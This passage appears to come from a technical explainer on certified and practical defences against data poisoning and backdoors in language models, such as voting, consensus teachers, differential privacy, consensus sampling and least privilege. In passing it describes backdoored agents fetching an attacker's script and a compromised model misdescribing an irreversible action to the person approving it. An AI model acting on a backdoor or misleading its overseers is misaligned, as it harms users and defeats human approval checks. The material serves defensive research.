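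The builder doesn't need to know whether the data is poisoned. If the vote on a live input is 38 to 12 and the attacker added at most 12 documents, the models would have given the same answer without those documents. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. The proof requires repeatable training, so Levine and Feizi sorted the data and fixed the random seeds.

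More parts allow a larger margin, but each model has less data to learn from. The table shows how many added or removed images the vote could tolerate while still provably classifying half of the test images correctly.

| Data set | Parts | Images tolerated | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
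| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |

For the photographs, which are harder to classify, splitting the data further reduced both the accuracy and the certificate. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each item to train several models. Dramatic improvement may not be possible, though. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they train each model in the most data-efficient way.

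### What voting would mean for pretraining

To tolerate 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to teach models to produce gibberish, a builder needs a margin of about 500 votes. That takes at least 500 models, and with exactly 500 they would all have to agree.

Splitting Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion pretraining tokens among 500 models would leave about 14 billion for each. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with about 700 million weights. The split would be impractical for a general-purpose assistant, because the builder would have to run all 500 models for every token of output, using about 355 billion weights to get answers from models far weaker than Instella-MoE.

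The certificate is also very pessimistic, because it assumes one document can completely control a model. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 100 documents were too few to corrupt even one model of about this size, so corrupting half of the 500 models would probably take more than 25,000. Splitting the data could therefore help in practice even when the certificate is small, but the builder would be relying on an experiment instead of a proof.

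### Votes on generated text

Text generation is harder to certify than classification because changing one token changes the context for every later token, and because many answers can be equally acceptable. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore certifies two properties separately. Stability means an attacker can't change the output at all. Validity means the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output, even if the wording changes.

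They tested validity on an agent that chooses which tool to use. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and trained an adapter on each part, always starting from the same one-billion-weight model. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent choose another tool. The adapters' vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running the adapters one after another on a single graphics chip increased the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds, although a builder with enough chips could run them at the same time.

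Stability was much harder to certify for longer answers. For one of the base models tested, a simple majority vote among 20 models trained on human preferences had an average of six tokens certified against one poisoned example, and only half a token against nine. But voting did much better against an actual attack than the certificates guaranteed. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, the most successful attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% of the time on the vote. That much poison would probably have reached all 20 parts of the data, so the certificate would have offered no guarantee against it.

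These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 adapters share the same base weights, so a backdoor in those weights could control all 500 votes.

### Keeping only what several suppliers teach

A dishonest supplier could corrupt every example in a data set, far more than a certificate for 249 examples covers. One solution is to put each supplier's data in its own part, so that the certificate covers a number of corrupted suppliers instead of a number of corrupted examples. But a builder with four suppliers would then have only four votes.

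Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, use a small number of suppliers differently. They train one teacher on each supplier's data, have the teachers jointly write new answers to the training prompts, and train a fresh student on those answers. In the simplest version, the score of each possible next token is

score(token) = the lowest probability that any teacher gives it,

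and the scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. If one teacher gives a token a 90% probability and another gives it 0.01%, its score is 0.01%. Averaging the two probabilities would leave it at about 45%. A second version keeps only those changes from the base model that all the teachers share.

In one experiment, both suppliers' data taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it to open with a different unwanted word. The student ended 94.1% of its answers with a joke and never used either opening word. The method also worked on hidden preferences for pandas and eagles, which the researchers passed on through lists of numbers, as Cloud and colleagues had done with owls. The student told jokes in 86.2% of answers, and its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's.

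Requiring all the teachers to agree matters when several suppliers are bad. When all four teachers had to agree on a change, the student gave bad medical advice in at most 5% of answers, even if three of the teachers had trained on such advice. When only three had to agree, 36 of the teachers' 80 joint answers contained bad advice. However, requiring unanimity also removes any useful skill missing from even one supplier's data.

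This method doesn't provide a certificate, and none of these experiments used a trigger. The method also fails if one attacker poses as several suppliers, so the builder still needs evidence of who made each data set.

### Limiting the influence of each document

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing individual training examples, but the same mathematics limits poisoning. During training, the program caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. If two data sets differ in k documents, then for any outcome

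P(outcome with one data set) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome with the other).

The number ε measures how much one document can matter, and practical versions add a small extra term, δ. The outcome could be a backdoor that makes the finished model obey a particular trigger. If ε is 0.01 and k is 250, the factor is e^2.5, or about 12, so a backdoor that would appear in one clean training run in a million could appear in at most about 12 poisoned runs in a million. If ε is 1, the factor is e^250, a number with 109 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound is then useless in practice.

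*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with one billion weights that Google pretrained with an ε of at most 2. The guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, so one of Souly and colleagues' documents would usually count as two or three sequences. Changing even one sequence could make an outcome up to 7.4 times as likely, plus a small extra term, δ. If the builder simply applies the definition repeatedly, the δ term exceeds 1 after 13 changed sequences, and the bound no longer rules out anything.

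This weak protection against poisoning greatly reduces accuracy. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of the questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. On a set of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8% and Gemma 3 scored 71.3%. The VaultGemma team compares their model's quality to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

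*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) shows that private fine-tuning also lowers accuracy. The second task in the table is to judge how two sentences are logically related, and random guessing would score about 33% on it.

| Model | Task | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Sorting news articles | 90.1% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
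| Llama, 1 billion weights | Relating two sentences | 79.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |
| VaultGemma | Sorting news articles | 90.7% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| VaultGemma | Relating two sentences | 59.9% | 37.7% | 36.3% |

The accuracy is already poor at values of ε hundreds of times too large to give a useful bound for 250 documents.

Better engineering may reduce this drawback, but part of it seems unavoidable. The training program can't distinguish a poisoned document from a rare fact, so a model that hardly responds to 250 documents will also hardly learn a fact that appears in only 250. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that a fact has to recur several times before a privately trained model learns it at all. They fine-tuned a model with six billion weights on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI topics too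 recent for its pretraining data. When the model wrote about those topics, 32.9% of its claims were correct before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.6% after private fine-tuning with an ε of 8, so the private version had apparently learned almost nothing about them.

### Using models of unrelated origin

Voting and differential privacy limit the effect of bad training data, but not of bad downloaded weights. For those, a builder can compare several finished models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a way to do this without knowing which ones are safe. The builder has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. The program picks a model at random, has it write an answer, and calculates how likely each of the k models was to write that answer. It accepts the answer with probability

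(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R failed attempts it gives no answer.

Suppose one of three models is backdoored and gives the attacker's command a 90% probability, while the other two each give it one in a million. With s set to 2, the program would accept the command about three times in a million. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. An attacker would therefore have to put the same backdoor in more than k − s models.

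The main difficulty is that two honest models rarely write the same long answer, so the program often gives no answer. In Narang and colleagues' experiment with jokes, a version of this method refused every request. The method is better suited to short outputs with few alternatives, such as a decision on whether to approve a payment. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) also reports that the method becomes much less secure when an attacker actively controls the unsafe models, and proposes a version that excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task.

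### How independent different models are

Models from different companies often share ingredients. Web crawls such as Common Crawl typically supply most pretraining data, as Graf and colleagues note, so one poisoned page could reach several companies' models. Many builders also train on text generated by the same few models. A lineage test can show that two models started from different weights, but it can't rule out shared training data.

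*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them.

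Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The errors of nine models from seven companies had an average correlation of 0.39, so their votes counted for only about as much as 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

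Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used probes on models' internal activations to judge whether claims were true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, joint false acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For two more accurate checkers that each accept 5% of false claims, the same drop in correlation would reduce joint acceptance from about 2.0% to 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.25% of false claims.

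These experiments measured ordinary mistakes, which may be a poor guide to backdoors. If someone edits one company's weights, another company's model is unlikely to have the same trigger, so comparing the two models could work very well. The measured correlations are more worrying when the problem comes from poisoned web text that both models share, or from common bad coding practices such as turning off certificate checks.

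### Limiting what the finished system can do

None of these designs rules out a backdoor, so the builder also has to limit what a backdoored model could do. Under least privilege, each part of the system gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that summarises email, for example, needs to read messages but not to send them or delete files. As Matsuoka points out, a model on an isolated machine can't send data out by itself, whatever its weights contain. Removing the agent's authority also blocks every route in the attack graph described earlier.

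Blocking connections to unapproved addresses would keep Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents from downloading the attacker's script, even if nobody had found the trigger. Before an irreversible action, such as deleting backups or transferring money, a separate program should wait for a person's approval. It should show that person the exact action, because a compromised model could describe it misleadingly.

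These limits work even if nobody knows whether the model is backdoored, but they don't change how it behaves within its permissions. A coding agent without internet access can still write a program with a hidden security flaw, and whoever runs that program later may have far broader permissions than the agent did.
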